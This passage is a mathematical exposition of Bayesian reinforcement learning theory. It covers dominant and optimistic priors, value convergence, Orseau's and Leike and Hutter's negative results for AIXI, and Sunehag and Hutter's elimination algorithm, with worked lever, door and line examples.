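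After history h_t, the density of the true future with respect to the predicted future is L/L_t. The total variation distance between them is half the expected difference between this density and 1:

d_t = E_ξ[ |L − L_t| given h_t ] / (2L_t).

The denominator tends to 2L, which is positive. It remains to show that the numerator tends to 0.

Under dominance, L_t never exceeds 1/c. Let W_m be the largest value of |L − L_k| over all k ≥ m, so W_m is also at most 1/c. For t ≥ m, the numerator is at most the expected value of W_m given h_t. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, this expectation converges to W_m as the history grows. W_m tends to 0 as m grows, because L_k converges to L, so the numerator also tends to 0.

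If μ is only absolutely continuous, L may be unbounded. The proof then splits L into the part up to a large cutoff and the excess above it. The bounded part behaves as before, and the contribution of the excess goes to zero as the cutoff grows, because L is finite with probability 1.

### From predictions to values

Let B = 1/(1−γ), the largest possible discounted reward. Sunehag and Hutter use the following inequality, which holds for every policy π and history h:

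|V^π_μ(h) − V^π_ξ(h)| ≤ B × d( μ(· | h, π), ξ(· | h, π) ).

To prove it, let G be the discounted reward from h onwards, which always lies between 0 and B. The expected value of G is the integral of the probability that G > x, taken over x from 0 to B. For every x, this probability differs between μ and ξ by at most the total variation distance. The interval has length B, so the expected values differ by at most B times that distance.

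With γ = 0.9, values range from 0 to 10, and a distance of 0.01 means they differ by at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99999, values range from 0 to 100,000, and the same distance means they can differ by up to 1,000. In Leike's version, values range from 0 to 1, so they differ by at most the distance itself.

Since dominance makes the distance tend to 0, it follows that

V^π_ξ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0

with μ-probability 1 along the history that π generates. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. Applied to the agent's own policy, it means that the agent eventually estimates correctly how much reward its behaviour will bring.

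Leike shows that this conclusion does not require full merging when γ is constant. Distant rewards then have little effect on the value, so it is enough for predictions to become accurate over every fixed number of future steps.

### Policies the agent does not follow

All of these convergence results apply along the history that the agent generates. They do not ensure that the agent learns what would happen if it acted differently.

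In the lever example, the agent switches to lever B after four zeros and then correctly estimates the value of its policy as 5. Because its weight on ν₁ stays at 1/82, it permanently estimates the value of always pulling lever A as about 4.05, when the true value is 8. Dominance holds for both policies with c = ½, but it guarantees accurate estimates for always pulling lever A only along the histories that this policy would generate.

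The guarantee can extend to other policies if the agent occasionally tries them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves, for the agent it studies, that predictions about another policy also converge at the times when the agent imitates that policy with at least some fixed positive probability. A Bayes-optimal agent may never try other policies in this way.

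## How to get good actions from dominance by adding optimism

An agent that predicts its own future accurately can still choose badly. In one example, an agent can either take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.6, or open a door. Every reward after it opens the door is 1 in environment μ and 0 in environment μ′. The true environment is μ, the agent gives the two environments equal weight, and γ is 0.9.

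Always taking the safe action has value 6. Opening the door has value 10 in μ and 0 in μ′, or 5 on average. Waiting before opening it does not help, since the safe action reveals nothing about the room. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never opens the door, and in μ it gets 6 when it could get 10. Yet ξ dominates μ with c = ½, and the agent's predictions are perfect from the start, since it expects and receives 0.6 at every step. Making the agent more patient would not help, because a higher γ raises the values of both choices in the same proportion.

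Realizability holds too, since μ is in the class {μ, μ′}, but this agent's behaviour depends only on ξ. It would still never open the door if the class were {ξ}, which does not contain μ. Realizability can help only an agent that uses the members of the class separately.

Sunehag and Hutter introduced optimistic agents in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). The best policy is worth 10 in μ and 6 in μ′, so an optimistic agent with the class {μ, μ′} follows the policy for μ and opens the door. It would also open the door if μ′ were the true environment, and would then receive no reward for the rest of its life. Asymptotic optimality permits this, as in the heaven-and-hell example.

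### How Bayes-optimal agents fail in larger classes

The door is an irreversible choice, but Bayes-optimal agents also fail where they could undo every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives reward ½. In environment ν_i, action 1 gives reward 0 before step i and 1 from step i onwards, and in ν_∞ it always gives 0. The agent assigns prior weight ½ to ν_∞ and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each ν_i.

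With γ = 0.9, a policy that tries action 1 once at the start, and continues with it only if it gets a reward, has value 5.875. Never trying it has value 5, so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every change up to step 100 and raises the weight of ν_∞ to 102/103. Trying action 1 again would then have value at most about 4.55, compared with 5 for action 0, so the agent never does. If the change comes at step 200, the agent misses it and gets 5 from then on, although 10 is available.

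Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (Orseau, 2010) disproved this and extended the negative result to every fixed prior. The proof uses dominance to show that the agent fails.

Consider a deterministic environment μ in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½, and an exploratory action starts a run of zero rewards that the agent cannot interrupt. Later runs last longer, so the value of starting one tends to 0. If the Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often, the value of its policy in μ would tend to 0 at the times it explored. Dominance makes the agent's estimates of its own value accurate, so V*_ξ would also tend to 0 at those times. But V*_ξ is at least w_μ V*_μ, because the agent could always switch to the best policy for μ, and the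 posterior weight of a deterministic environment that fits the history never drops below its prior weight. With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is 5w_μ. The agent therefore explores only finitely often.

The agent must therefore stop exploring at some time t₀. Now take a second computable environment that is identical to μ until t₀ but in which the exploratory action always pays 1 afterwards. The agent's universal prior dominates this environment too. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it never explores after t₀ and gets 5 forever when 10 is available.

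Orseau's failure occurs under every prior, but only in certain environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some priors make AIXI fail far more widely. They take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define an environment ν that copies ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, every reward in ν is 0. They then mix ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 1 to ε to get a new mixture ξ′, which they call a dogmatic prior.

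With ε = 0.1, ξ′ gives weight 10/11 to ν and 1/11 to ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so the weights never change. Deviating from π has value 0 in ν and at most 10 in ξ (for γ = 0.9), so its value under ξ′ is at most 10/11. The agent therefore follows π as long as the value of π under ξ is above 1. π can be any computable policy, including "always take action 0".

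The new mixture is still universal. It dominates every environment that ξ dominates, with a constant at least 1/11 as large, so the bound on total prediction error rises by at most ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. Although this change barely affects the prediction bound, it can make the agent follow π entirely. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorems of sequence prediction, which limit the effect of choosing a different universal Turing machine.

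They also construct an indifference prior for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Its programs begin with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, and every scrambling has the same weight. The actions therefore have no effect on the predicted percepts, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. The universal Turing machine that defines this prior is unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer.

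### One optimistic prior

In the door example, the best policy under ξ is worth 6, but the best policy in μ is worth 10. The prior is too pessimistic about what the agent could achieve. Sunehag and Hutter prove that dominance is enough for good behaviour if the prior does not have this defect. Their Theorem 19 makes two assumptions about a Bayes-optimal agent π* with prior ξ:

- ξ dominates μ.
- With probability 1, there is a time after which V*_ξ(h_t) ≥ V*_μ(h_t) along the agent's own history.

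The second assumption is the optimism condition. Under these assumptions, V*_μ(h_t) − V^π*_μ(h_t) tends to 0 with probability 1, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in μ.

For the proof, let d_t be the total variation distance between the true and predicted futures under π*, and let B = 1/(1−γ). Then

V^π*_μ(h_t) ≥ V^π*_ξ(h_t) − B d_t = V*_ξ(h_t) − B d_t ≥ V*_μ(h_t) − B d_t.

The first inequality follows from the bound on the difference between two values of the same policy. The equality holds because a policy that is optimal in ξ from the start remains optimal after every history it can reach. The last inequality is the optimism condition. Dominance makes d_t tend to 0, so the agent's value converges to the optimal value.

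The first two steps, which use only dominance, say more than the proof needs. They show that V^π*_μ(h_t) and V*_ξ(h_t) become equal in the limit, so

V*_μ(h_t) − V^π*_μ(h_t) = V*_μ(h_t) − V*_ξ(h_t) + a term that tends to 0.

The agent's loss eventually equals the amount by which its prior undervalues the best available policy. This is 10 − 6 = 4 in the door example and 8 − 5 = 3 for the agent stuck on lever B. Because the loss is never negative, V*_ξ cannot stay above V*_μ by a fixed margin forever, and experience corrects a prior that overvalues what the agent is doing.

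The optimism condition can therefore be relaxed to allow a shortfall that tends to 0, and the relaxed condition is both necessary and sufficient. The relaxation matters even in the lever example. If ν₁ is the true environment and has weight w, then V*_ξ is at most 8w + 5(1−w), which is always below 8. Sunehag and Hutter's original condition therefore fails on every history, even when the agent keeps pulling lever A and the shortfall tends to 0.

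The equivalence also limits what the theorem establishes by itself, because given dominance, assuming optimism is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. The practical problem is to find priors that satisfy the optimism condition, and Orseau's result implies that no single prior satisfies it for every computable environment.

### The line environment

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the theorem with six states in a row, s₁ to s₆. The agent starts at s₁ and can move left or right. State s₁ pays 0 and states s₂ to s₅ pay −1. The last state pays +1 in one environment, the "good line", and −1 in the other, the "bad line". (Sunehag and Hutter call these ν₁ and ν₂ and write that walking to the end is optimal in ν₂, but by their own definitions it is optimal in ν₁.)

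Let γ be 0.9, and let each move earn the reward of the state it leads to. On the good line, the agent receives −1 for four steps and then +1 forever, which is worth −3.44 + 6.56 = 3.12. On the bad line, the best it can do after reaching s₆ is to walk back, so it receives −1 nine times in total, which is worth −6.13. Staying at s₁ is worth 0 on both lines.

| Prior | Value of walking to s₆ and returning if it pays −1 | Bayes-optimal choice |
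|---|---|---|
| Good line only | 3.12 | Walk |
| Bad line only | −6.13 | Stay |
| Good and bad lines, equal weights | −1.50 | Stay |
| Good line, bad line and a line whose last state pays 10, equal weights | 19.72 | Walk |

With only the first two environments in the mixture, the agent never leaves s₁, even if the good line is the true environment. Adding a third environment with a very high reward at s₆ makes walking there worthwhile, even if this third environment is not the true one. When the agent arrives, it learns from the reward which environment it is in. From then on, V*_ξ equals V*_μ, so the optimism condition holds and the agent acts optimally.

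The required reward depends on the third environment's weight. A prior based on simplicity might give that environment a weight of only 1% and divide the rest equally between the other two. The reward in its last state would then have to be at least 23.2 to make the agent walk.

If the largest reward is 10, rescaling these rewards to lie between 0 and 1 leaves a reward of only 2/11 at the end of the good line, so the third environment can have a much higher reward than the true one. In the door example, μ already gives the maximum reward, so no hypothesis can have a higher one. An added hypothesis can still help by increasing the total weight on hypotheses in which the door leads to reward 1. The agent opens the door once this weight exceeds 0.6.

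A single optimistic hypothesis also stops encouraging exploration once the agent has tested it. Suppose the line had ten side branches, each requiring a separate trip that sacrifices reward. Finding less reward than expected at s₆ would rule out a hypothesis about s₆ but would give the agent no reason to visit the branches. The prior would need more hypotheses to make each trip worthwhile.

### Several priors

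Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 21 covers an optimistic agent that has a finite set Ξ of priors and chooses the most promising one at every step. The agent is asymptotically optimal in μ if every prior in Ξ dominates μ and, with probability 1, there is a time after which at least one prior ξ_t in Ξ satisfies V*_{ξ_t}(h_t) ≥ V*_μ(h_t) at each step t. Different priors may satisfy this inequality at different times, so no single prior has to satisfy it at every step.

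In the door example, suppose one prior gives μ a weight of ½ and another gives it 0.9. Under the first prior, the safe action is worth 6 and the door is worth 5. Under the second, the door is worth 9. The agent opens the door, because one favourable prior is enough to make it act even when the other favours the safe action. The first reward of 1 then raises the weight of μ to 1 under both priors.

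The lever example is harder. Suppose the two priors are ½ν₁ + ½ν₂ and 0.9ν₁ + 0.1ν₂, and ν₁ is true. The optimistic agent always uses the second prior, since more weight on ν₁ never lowers the value of the best policy. An agent with only the first prior abandons lever A after an opening run of four zeros, which has probability 0.0016. An agent with both priors may abandon it only after six zeros, which have probability 0.000064. The optimism condition therefore still fails with positive probability.

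Adding ν₁ itself to Ξ would satisfy the condition, because ν₁ always values lever A at 8. Every prior in the set also dominates ν₁. But ν₁ does not dominate ν₂, and if ν₂ is the true environment, the agent pulls lever A forever for a value of 4 when lever B would give 5. Meeting one of the theorem's two assumptions can therefore make the other harder to meet. To dominate ν₂, a prior must give it some credence, and that credence can grow after bad luck until the prior is no longer optimistic about ν₁.

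In *Optimistic AIXI* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter propose using multiple priors to weaken the conditions for asymptotic optimality and make the choice of prior less arbitrary. AIXI's priors could come from several universal machines, for which their later paper suggests programming languages such as C or Haskell, or the lambda calculus, a minimal formal system for computation. A dogmatic prior in such a set could not by itself confine the agent to π, because the agent would deviate whenever another prior gave a deviation a higher value.

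### Why changing priors does no harm

The agent in Theorem 21 may follow one prior's plan for a single step and then switch to another's, so its policy need not be optimal under any of the priors. To handle this in the proof, Sunehag and Hutter construct an environment ν̂ that switches in the same way. After each history h, ν̂ uses the percept probabilities of ξ_h, the prior the agent is using at that point.

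Let W(h) be the highest value under any prior in Ξ after history h. The agent's action is the first step of the best policy for ξ_h, so W(h) is the expected next reward plus γ times the value that ξ_h gives to continuing. That value is at most W(h′), where h′ is the new history. Therefore

W(h) ≤ E[ r + γ W(h′) ],

with the expectation taken under ξ_h. Applying this inequality n times gives the expected reward of the optimistic agent π° over n steps in ν̂, plus a remainder of at most γⁿB. As n grows, the remainder vanishes and

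W(h) ≤ V^π°_ν̂(h).

This is Lemma 24. The agent switches priors only when another one gives at least as high an expected value, so switching never lowers the value it expects.

Lemma 25 connects ν̂ to the true environment. Suppose that μ and all the priors agree about the value of π° to within δ after every history. Changing priors at the next step then alters the value by at most γδ, at the step after that by at most γ²δ, and so on. Replacing the first prior by μ adds at most δ. The total is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = Bδ, which gives

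V^π°_μ(h) ≥ V^π°_ν̂(h) − Bδ ≥ W(h) − Bδ.

Under the optimism condition, W(h) is at least V*_μ(h), so the agent is within Bδ of optimal. For example, when γ = 0.9, agreement to within δ = 0.01 puts the agent within 0.1 of optimal.

The agreement holds because each prior's predictions merge with the truth along the history that π° generates. Since Ξ is finite, all of them are close to the truth after some finite time. Sunehag and Hutter's lemma requires agreement after every possible continuation, while merging ensures it only for continuations that are likely under μ. This is enough because the unlikely continuations contribute little to the value.

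The same inequalities extend Orseau's argument to optimistic agents. Suppose every prior in a finite set Ξ is universal, and the agent is in the environment where exploration leads to ever longer runs of zeros. If it explored infinitely often, V^π°_μ would tend to 0 at those moments, and so would W. But W cannot fall below w_μ V*_μ for any of the priors. So the agent eventually stops exploring and misses any later improvement, no matter how many universal priors the finite set contains. *Optimistic AIXI* accordingly says that optimism alleviates AIXI's premature end to exploration.

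### Countably many priors

Theorem 46 extends the approach to a countable list of priors. The agent starts with a finite working set and adds the priors on the list one at a time. It never removes any, since they all merge with the truth. The theorem assumes that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every prior, which is a slightly weaker condition than dominance.

Sunehag and Hutter call a time step a point of ε-inconfidence if two priors in the agent's working set assign the optimistic policy values that differ by more than ε. The agent adds the next prior whenever the number of these points so far is below a budget N(t), which grows without limit. For any fixed working set, merging allows only finitely many such points, so the budget eventually exceeds their number. Every prior on the list therefore enters the working set.

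The theorem mainly bounds the number of ε-errors, which are steps where the agent's choice is worth at least ε less than the best one. With probability 1, the number of ε-errors up to any time exceeds the number of points of ε-inconfidence by at most a constant. Sunehag and Hutter prove this for γ = 0, where only the next reward matters. For larger γ, further errors can occur shortly before a new prior enters (within about 46 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1).

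As stated, the optimism condition requires only that for every history some prior on the list is optimistic, but the proof needs an optimistic prior to be in the working set from some time on. Suppose γ is 0, a safe lever pays 0.6 and a second lever always pays 1. Each prior gives even odds that the second lever always pays 1 or never pays, except at one particular step, where it assigns probability 1 to a payment. If the prior that guarantees a payment at step t always enters the working set after step t, the agent never has a reason to try the second lever. Every prior in its working set gives the safe lever a payoff of 0.6, so there are no points of inconfidence, yet the agent makes an error of 0.4 at every step. A single prior that is optimistic after every history would prevent this, because it must eventually enter the working set and then stays there.

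Even with this repair, the theorem does not establish weak asymptotic optimality. A new prior can cause a long period of disagreement. Sunehag and Hutter have no bound on its length, so they cannot choose a budget that makes the average number of errors tend to 0. They think it is more promising to eliminate implausible hypotheses, which requires a different assumption about the truth.

### How restrictive the optimism condition is

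Whether a prior is optimistic depends on the true environment and on the history the agent's choices produce, so a designer usually cannot check the condition in advance. The clearest exception is an environment whose rewards are far below the maximum, where hypotheses with high rewards can make exploration worthwhile. Sunehag and Hutter call the condition for a single prior restrictive. They regard the version for several priors as milder, and it holds trivially if the true environment is one of the priors. But the result then depends partly on realizability, and all the other priors must still dominate the true environment.

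An older condition concerns the class of environments instead of the prior. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls a policy self-optimizing if its average value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. He proves that if any such policy exists, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimizing.

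A policy's shortfall in an environment is the optimal value there minus the policy's value. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall over the class, weighted by the prior. A self-optimizing policy's average shortfall tends to 0, so the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. The Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ is at most 1/w_μ times its average shortfall, so it also tends to 0.

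The classes {μ, μ′} in the door and heaven-and-hell examples have no self-optimizing policy, because any policy that opens the door does badly in μ′ and any other policy does badly in μ. The main class that does have one is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An optimistic prior can succeed even where there are traps. If the agent gives μ a weight of 0.9, it opens the door and is optimal from then on.

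Hutter's result also relies on the agent planning further and further ahead. In the lever example, an agent that plans for a million steps can pull lever A a thousand times and, if ν₂ is true, lose only 100 in expected reward out of 500,000. A self-optimizing policy therefore exists, and the Bayes-optimal agent's average reward converges to the best possible as its planning horizon grows. With γ fixed at 0.9, those thousand pulls would take up the whole future the agent cares about. A higher γ also fixes the agent's behavior in the line environment without a third hypothesis, since the agent with equal weights walks to the end if γ is above about 0.93. But for any fixed γ, a dogmatic prior can make trying an action look too dangerous, even in an environment where no mistake is permanent.

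Both conditions lead to agents that explore enough to find the best policy, which is not always desirable. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment makes every event either happen or become permanently inaccessible, provided the true environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. These events include the agent's own destruction, so Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that the risk is no longer worth taking.

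## Why deterministic environments cannot each be assumed to dominate the truth

The results on dominant priors apply to an optimistic agent only if every environment in its set dominates the true one. Sunehag and Hutter remark that for sets of deterministic environments, "one could not have introduced the domination assumption". They don't prove this, but a short proof exists.

Suppose ν is deterministic and dominates μ with constant c. Given any finite sequence of actions, ν assigns probability 1 to a single sequence of percepts and 0 to all the others. Dominance means μ never exceeds 1/c times ν, so μ also assigns 0 to all the others. The probabilities under μ add up to 1, so μ assigns probability 1 to the same sequence as ν. This is true for every sequence of actions, so μ and ν are the same environment.

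A deterministic environment therefore dominates only itself. If the truth μ is deterministic, {μ} is the only non-empty set of deterministic priors that all dominate it, and an agent with this set has nothing to learn. If the truth is random, no deterministic environment dominates it. In the door example, opening the door yields a reward of 1 with probability 1 in μ and probability 0 in μ′, so μ′ does not dominate μ. The theorems on dominant priors therefore do not apply to the optimistic agent with the set {μ, μ′}, even though that agent opens the door and acts optimally.

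The proof uses only the fact that histories with probability 0 under ν also have probability 0 under μ. This is local absolute continuity, the weakest of the four conditions compared earlier, so replacing dominance with a weaker one of these conditions would not avoid the problem.

Sunehag and Hutter point out that if every prior dominates the truth, removing any of them could only worsen the guarantees. With deterministic hypotheses, however, keeping all of them can be disastrous, because an optimistic agent may continue to follow one that its rewards have already contradicted.

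### Mixtures over deterministic environments

The proof applies to individual deterministic environments. A mixture of them is usually stochastic, and a mixture over a countable class dominates each member with c equal to that member's weight. The mixture's probability for a history is the total weight of the members that would have produced it, given the same actions. This total shrinks as more members become inconsistent with the history, but it never drops below the weight of the true environment.

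Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives a simple error bound from this. If the mixture gives the true next percept probability x, it gives false percepts a total probability of 1 − x, which is at most −ln x. The sum of these errors over the agent's whole life is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the truth. The predictions also merge with the truth, which can be proved without martingales. The probability that the mixture gives the true path decreases to a limit of at least w. Given the history so far, the probability of the true path from step t to any later step is the ratio of two terms in this sequence, so it tends to 1 as t grows.

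For example, suppose a lamp is lit at first and goes out permanently at step k, and the class contains one environment for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, with weight 2^(−k). As long as the lamp is lit, the mixture assigns a probability of ½ that it will go out at the next step. If it goes out at step 10, the mixture's probability for the true path falls to 2^(−10) by that step and stays there. The probabilities the mixture assigns to false percepts at each step add up to 5, within the bound of 10 ln 2, or about 6.9.

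This mixture also dominates some random environments, such as one that tosses a coin once to choose between two members. But no mixture over a countable class of deterministic environments can dominate an environment that tosses a fair coin at every step.

To prove this, choose any small ε and find a finite number N of members whose weights add up to at least 1 − ε. For given actions, these members produce at most N of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses. All the other sequences together have probability at most ε under the mixture, so at least one of them has probability at most ε/(2ⁿ − N). Its true probability is 2^(−n), so the ratio of the two is at most

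ε × 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ − N),

which tends to ε as n grows. Since ε can be as small as we like, no positive c works. For example, if 1,000 members carry 99.9% of the weight, then after 20 tosses the mixture gives some sequence only about a thousandth of its true probability.

Absolute continuity fails as well. For given actions, a countable class of deterministic environments produces only countably many infinite sequences. The mixture gives this set probability 1, but the fair coin gives it probability 0, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1.

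*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes every stochastic environment as equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. For endless coin tosses, this is true only if the mixture covers uncountably many environments and gives each one weight zero, as the uniform distribution over infinite sequences does.

### Solomonoff's mixture and its random tape

Ray Solomonoff's prior for sequence prediction seems to be a counterexample. Hutter describes it as a weighted mixture over deterministic programs, yet it dominates fair coin tosses. It gives a sequence x the probability

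M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum includes every program p that makes a universal machine print an output starting with x, except those that merely extend a shorter program that already does so.

In this sum, 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the probability that an endless tape of fair coin tosses begins with p. It is not the prior weight of p on a fixed list, since the programs in the sum are different for each x, and the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ already have a total weight of 1. The machine can keep reading new random bits for as long as it runs, so the mixture is over infinite tapes, of which there are uncountably many.

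Suppose a 20-bit instruction makes the machine copy the rest of the tape to its output. The probability that the tape begins with this instruction followed by a given n-bit sequence is 2^(−20) × 2^(−n). M therefore dominates fair coin tosses with c at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

The same tape can supply other probabilities. To produce a reward with probability 0.8, a program can read the next bits as a binary fraction until it is clear whether the fraction is below 0.8. If the first bit is 0, the fraction is below 0.5, so the program returns 1 at once. If the first three bits are 111, the fraction is at least 0.875, so the program returns 0. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) proves that a suitable process can generate any computable distribution from fair coin tosses.

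Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that Solomonoff's construction and mixtures over all lower semicomputable environments define exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value assigned to the empty sequence. Earlier work had shown only that each kind of prior dominates the other. Every program for their universal machine consists of a code for some machine T, followed by input for T. Grouping the programs by their codes turns the sum into

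M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of T's code) × λ_T(x),

where λ_T(x) is the probability that T's output starts with x when its input is random. Each λ_T is a lower semicomputable environment, and every such environment is λ_T for some T. M is therefore a countable mixture after all, but its members are stochastic, and it dominates each of them with c equal to the weight of a code.

For the converse, Wood and colleagues build a machine that reproduces the weights of a given mixture. They split each weight into a sum of powers of ½ and assign a code to each part. For example, an environment with weight ⅜ could get one code of two bits and another of three, since ¼ + ⅛ = ⅜.

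The tape has to be random, but its bits need not be fair. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proves that any computable source of input bits yields the same set of priors, provided it gives each single infinite sequence probability 0. For example, the bits could come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The tape cannot always contain the same bits, because each machine would then have only one possible output.

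Wood and colleagues also find priors that dominate every lower semicomputable environment without being universal mixtures. In a universal mixture, the probabilities of the possible next bits always add up to less than 1, because some programs print a sequence and then nothing more. Wood and colleagues change a dominant prior so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. These probabilities add up to 1, so the new prior can't be a universal mixture, but it is still dominant. The proofs that predictions converge require only dominance, so they cover the new prior too. The earlier method of rewriting a dominating prior as a mixture that includes the truth requires the truth's probabilities to add up to 1, so it does not apply to environments whose probabilities add up to less.

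*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a similar pair of definitions for environments that respond to actions, and the two agree up to a constant factor. In the program version, the machine can read only the actions up to time t before it prints percept t.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, conclude that acting on beliefs about deterministic programs is identical to acting on beliefs about a much larger class of stochastic environments. This is true of a Bayes-optimal agent, because its behaviour depends only on the mixture. An optimistic agent that treated each deterministic environment as a separate hypothesis would act very differently. Suppose that one lever pays 1 or 0 according to a fair coin toss, and another always pays 0.6. After any history, some deterministic environment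 fits the observations so far and has the first lever pay 1 on every future pull. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first lever is worth 10 in that environment, so the agent pulls it forever. Its true expected value is only 5, while the second lever would give 6.

### When a stochastic prior dominates a deterministic truth

If μ is deterministic, it gives the true path probability 1, so dominance requires ξ to give every initial part of that path a probability of at least c. Dominance requires nothing for other histories, because μ gives them probability zero. Sunehag and Hutter say informally that if the truth is deterministic and the agent is merely ignorant of it, dominance means that the prior gives the truth positive probability.

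Even if ξ gives each true percept a high probability, the product of these probabilities can tend to zero.

| Probability of the true percept at step t | Product after 10 steps | Product after 1,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(t+1) | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(t+1)² | 0.545 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 2^(−t) | 0.289 | 0.289 | about 0.289 |

A predictor that gives the true percept probability 0.99 at every step does not dominate the truth, because 0.99^t tends to 0. One that gives it probability 1 − 2^(−t) at step t does dominate the truth, although it starts at only ½. If every one-step probability is positive, their product has a positive limit exactly when the probabilities given to false percepts have a finite sum. That sum is infinite in the first two rows, 0.64 in the third and 1 in the last.

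The middle two rows come from predicting a coin that always lands heads. The first uses a uniform prior over the coin's bias, which does not dominate this coin because its predictions converge to certainty too slowly. Hutter fixes this by putting half the prior weight on the always-heads coin and spreading the other half uniformly. The mixture's probability of tails then shrinks like 1/(t+1)², and the mixture dominates the true coin with c = ½.

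### Dominance along the agent's own path

So far, the same constant c has had to work for all sequences of actions. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses a weaker requirement, which it calls universality for a class. For every sequence of actions and percepts that some environment in the class would produce, the probability of the percepts given the actions must stay above a positive constant, which can differ between sequences.

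Suppose an agent can press a button at any time. If it first does so at step k, the prior gives the true response probability 2^(−k) and predicts everything else perfectly. For any sequence of actions, the prior's probability for the true path stays above a positive constant. But the agent can wait arbitrarily long before pressing the button, so no single positive constant bounds this probability from below for all sequences, and the prior does not dominate the truth. Predictions still merge with the truth under any fixed deterministic policy, because merging depends only on the histories that this policy can produce.

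For a given policy π, ν dominates μ along π's path if ν(h | π) ≥ c μ(h | π) for every history h. Two different deterministic environments can satisfy this. In the door example, a policy that always takes the safe action gets a reward of 0.6 at every step in both μ and μ′. Both environments assign probability 1 to the same history, so each dominates the other along this path with c = 1. Neither dominates the other under a policy that opens the door.

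A deterministic environment ν either predicts the whole true path correctly, in which case c is 1, or makes a mistake, after which it assigns the history probability 0 forever. In the first case, ν also gives the policy exactly its true value at every step, however wrong ν may be about other actions.

Sunehag and Hutter call a deterministic environment consistent if it would have produced the agent's history given the same actions, and their agent discards every inconsistent hypothesis. If the class is finite and contains the truth, the agent eventually stops discarding hypotheses. From then on, each remaining hypothesis agrees with the truth along the agent's path, so it dominates the truth there with c = 1.

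The designer can't assume this dominance in advance, because it depends on which hypotheses the agent's actions test. It also doesn't prevent bad choices, since an agent that always takes the safe action never eliminates μ or μ′, even if opening the door would be better.

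## Deterministic classes that contain the truth

A deterministic environment dominates only itself, so an agent that treats several deterministic environments as separate hypotheses cannot rely on dominance. Sunehag and Hutter instead assume that the true environment μ belongs to a finite class M of deterministic environments. The agent can then discard any environment that makes a wrong prediction, because that environment cannot be μ.

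### The elimination algorithm

The agent starts with the whole class M as its working set and follows these steps:

1. For each environment in the working set, find the value of its best policy from the current history. Adopt the environment with the highest value as the current hypothesis.
2. Follow the best policy for the current hypothesis. After each percept, remove every environment that predicted a different one.
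3. If this removes the current hypothesis, return to step 1. Otherwise continue with the same policy.

In one example, the agent can press button X, Y or Z. The class contains three environments, γ is 0.9, and the true environment is ν₃.

| Environment | Reward from X | Reward from Y | Reward from Z | Value of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.7 | 0.5 for the first five presses, then 1 | 0 | 7.95 |
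| ν₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7 |
| ν₃ (true) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 |

The agent adopts ν₁ and presses Y. All three environments predict the first five rewards correctly. The sixth press returns 0.5 again, but ν₁ predicted 1, so the agent removes ν₁. The other two environments now tie. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* breaks ties by position in the list, so the agent adopts ν₂ and presses X from then on.

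Both remaining environments predict every later reward correctly, so the agent never learns that ν₂ is false. This does no harm, because pressing X is also the best policy in ν₃.

### Exact optimality from some time on

Theorem 27 of Sunehag and Hutter states that if μ is in M, there is a finite time T after which the agent π° is exactly optimal:

V^π°_μ(h_t) = V*_μ(h_t) for all t ≥ T.

For the proof, let M_t be the working set at time t. M is finite, so the agent can remove environments only finitely often. Let T be a time after the last removal. The working set is never empty, because μ generates the percepts and so is never removed for a wrong prediction. This is the first place where the proof uses μ ∈ M.

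From T onwards, the agent follows a single policy π*, which is optimal for a single environment ν*, and ν* predicts every percept correctly. Therefore

V^π°_μ(h_t) = V^π*_ν*(h_t) = max V*_ν(h_t) ≥ V*_μ(h_t),

where the maximum is over all ν in M_t. The first equality holds because μ and ν* give the agent the same rewards. The second requires ν* to be still the most promising environment in the working set. The inequality is the other place where the proof uses μ ∈ M, since the maximum includes μ itself. No policy can do better than V*_μ(h_t), so the agent's value is equal to it.

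### Why the proof needs time-consistency

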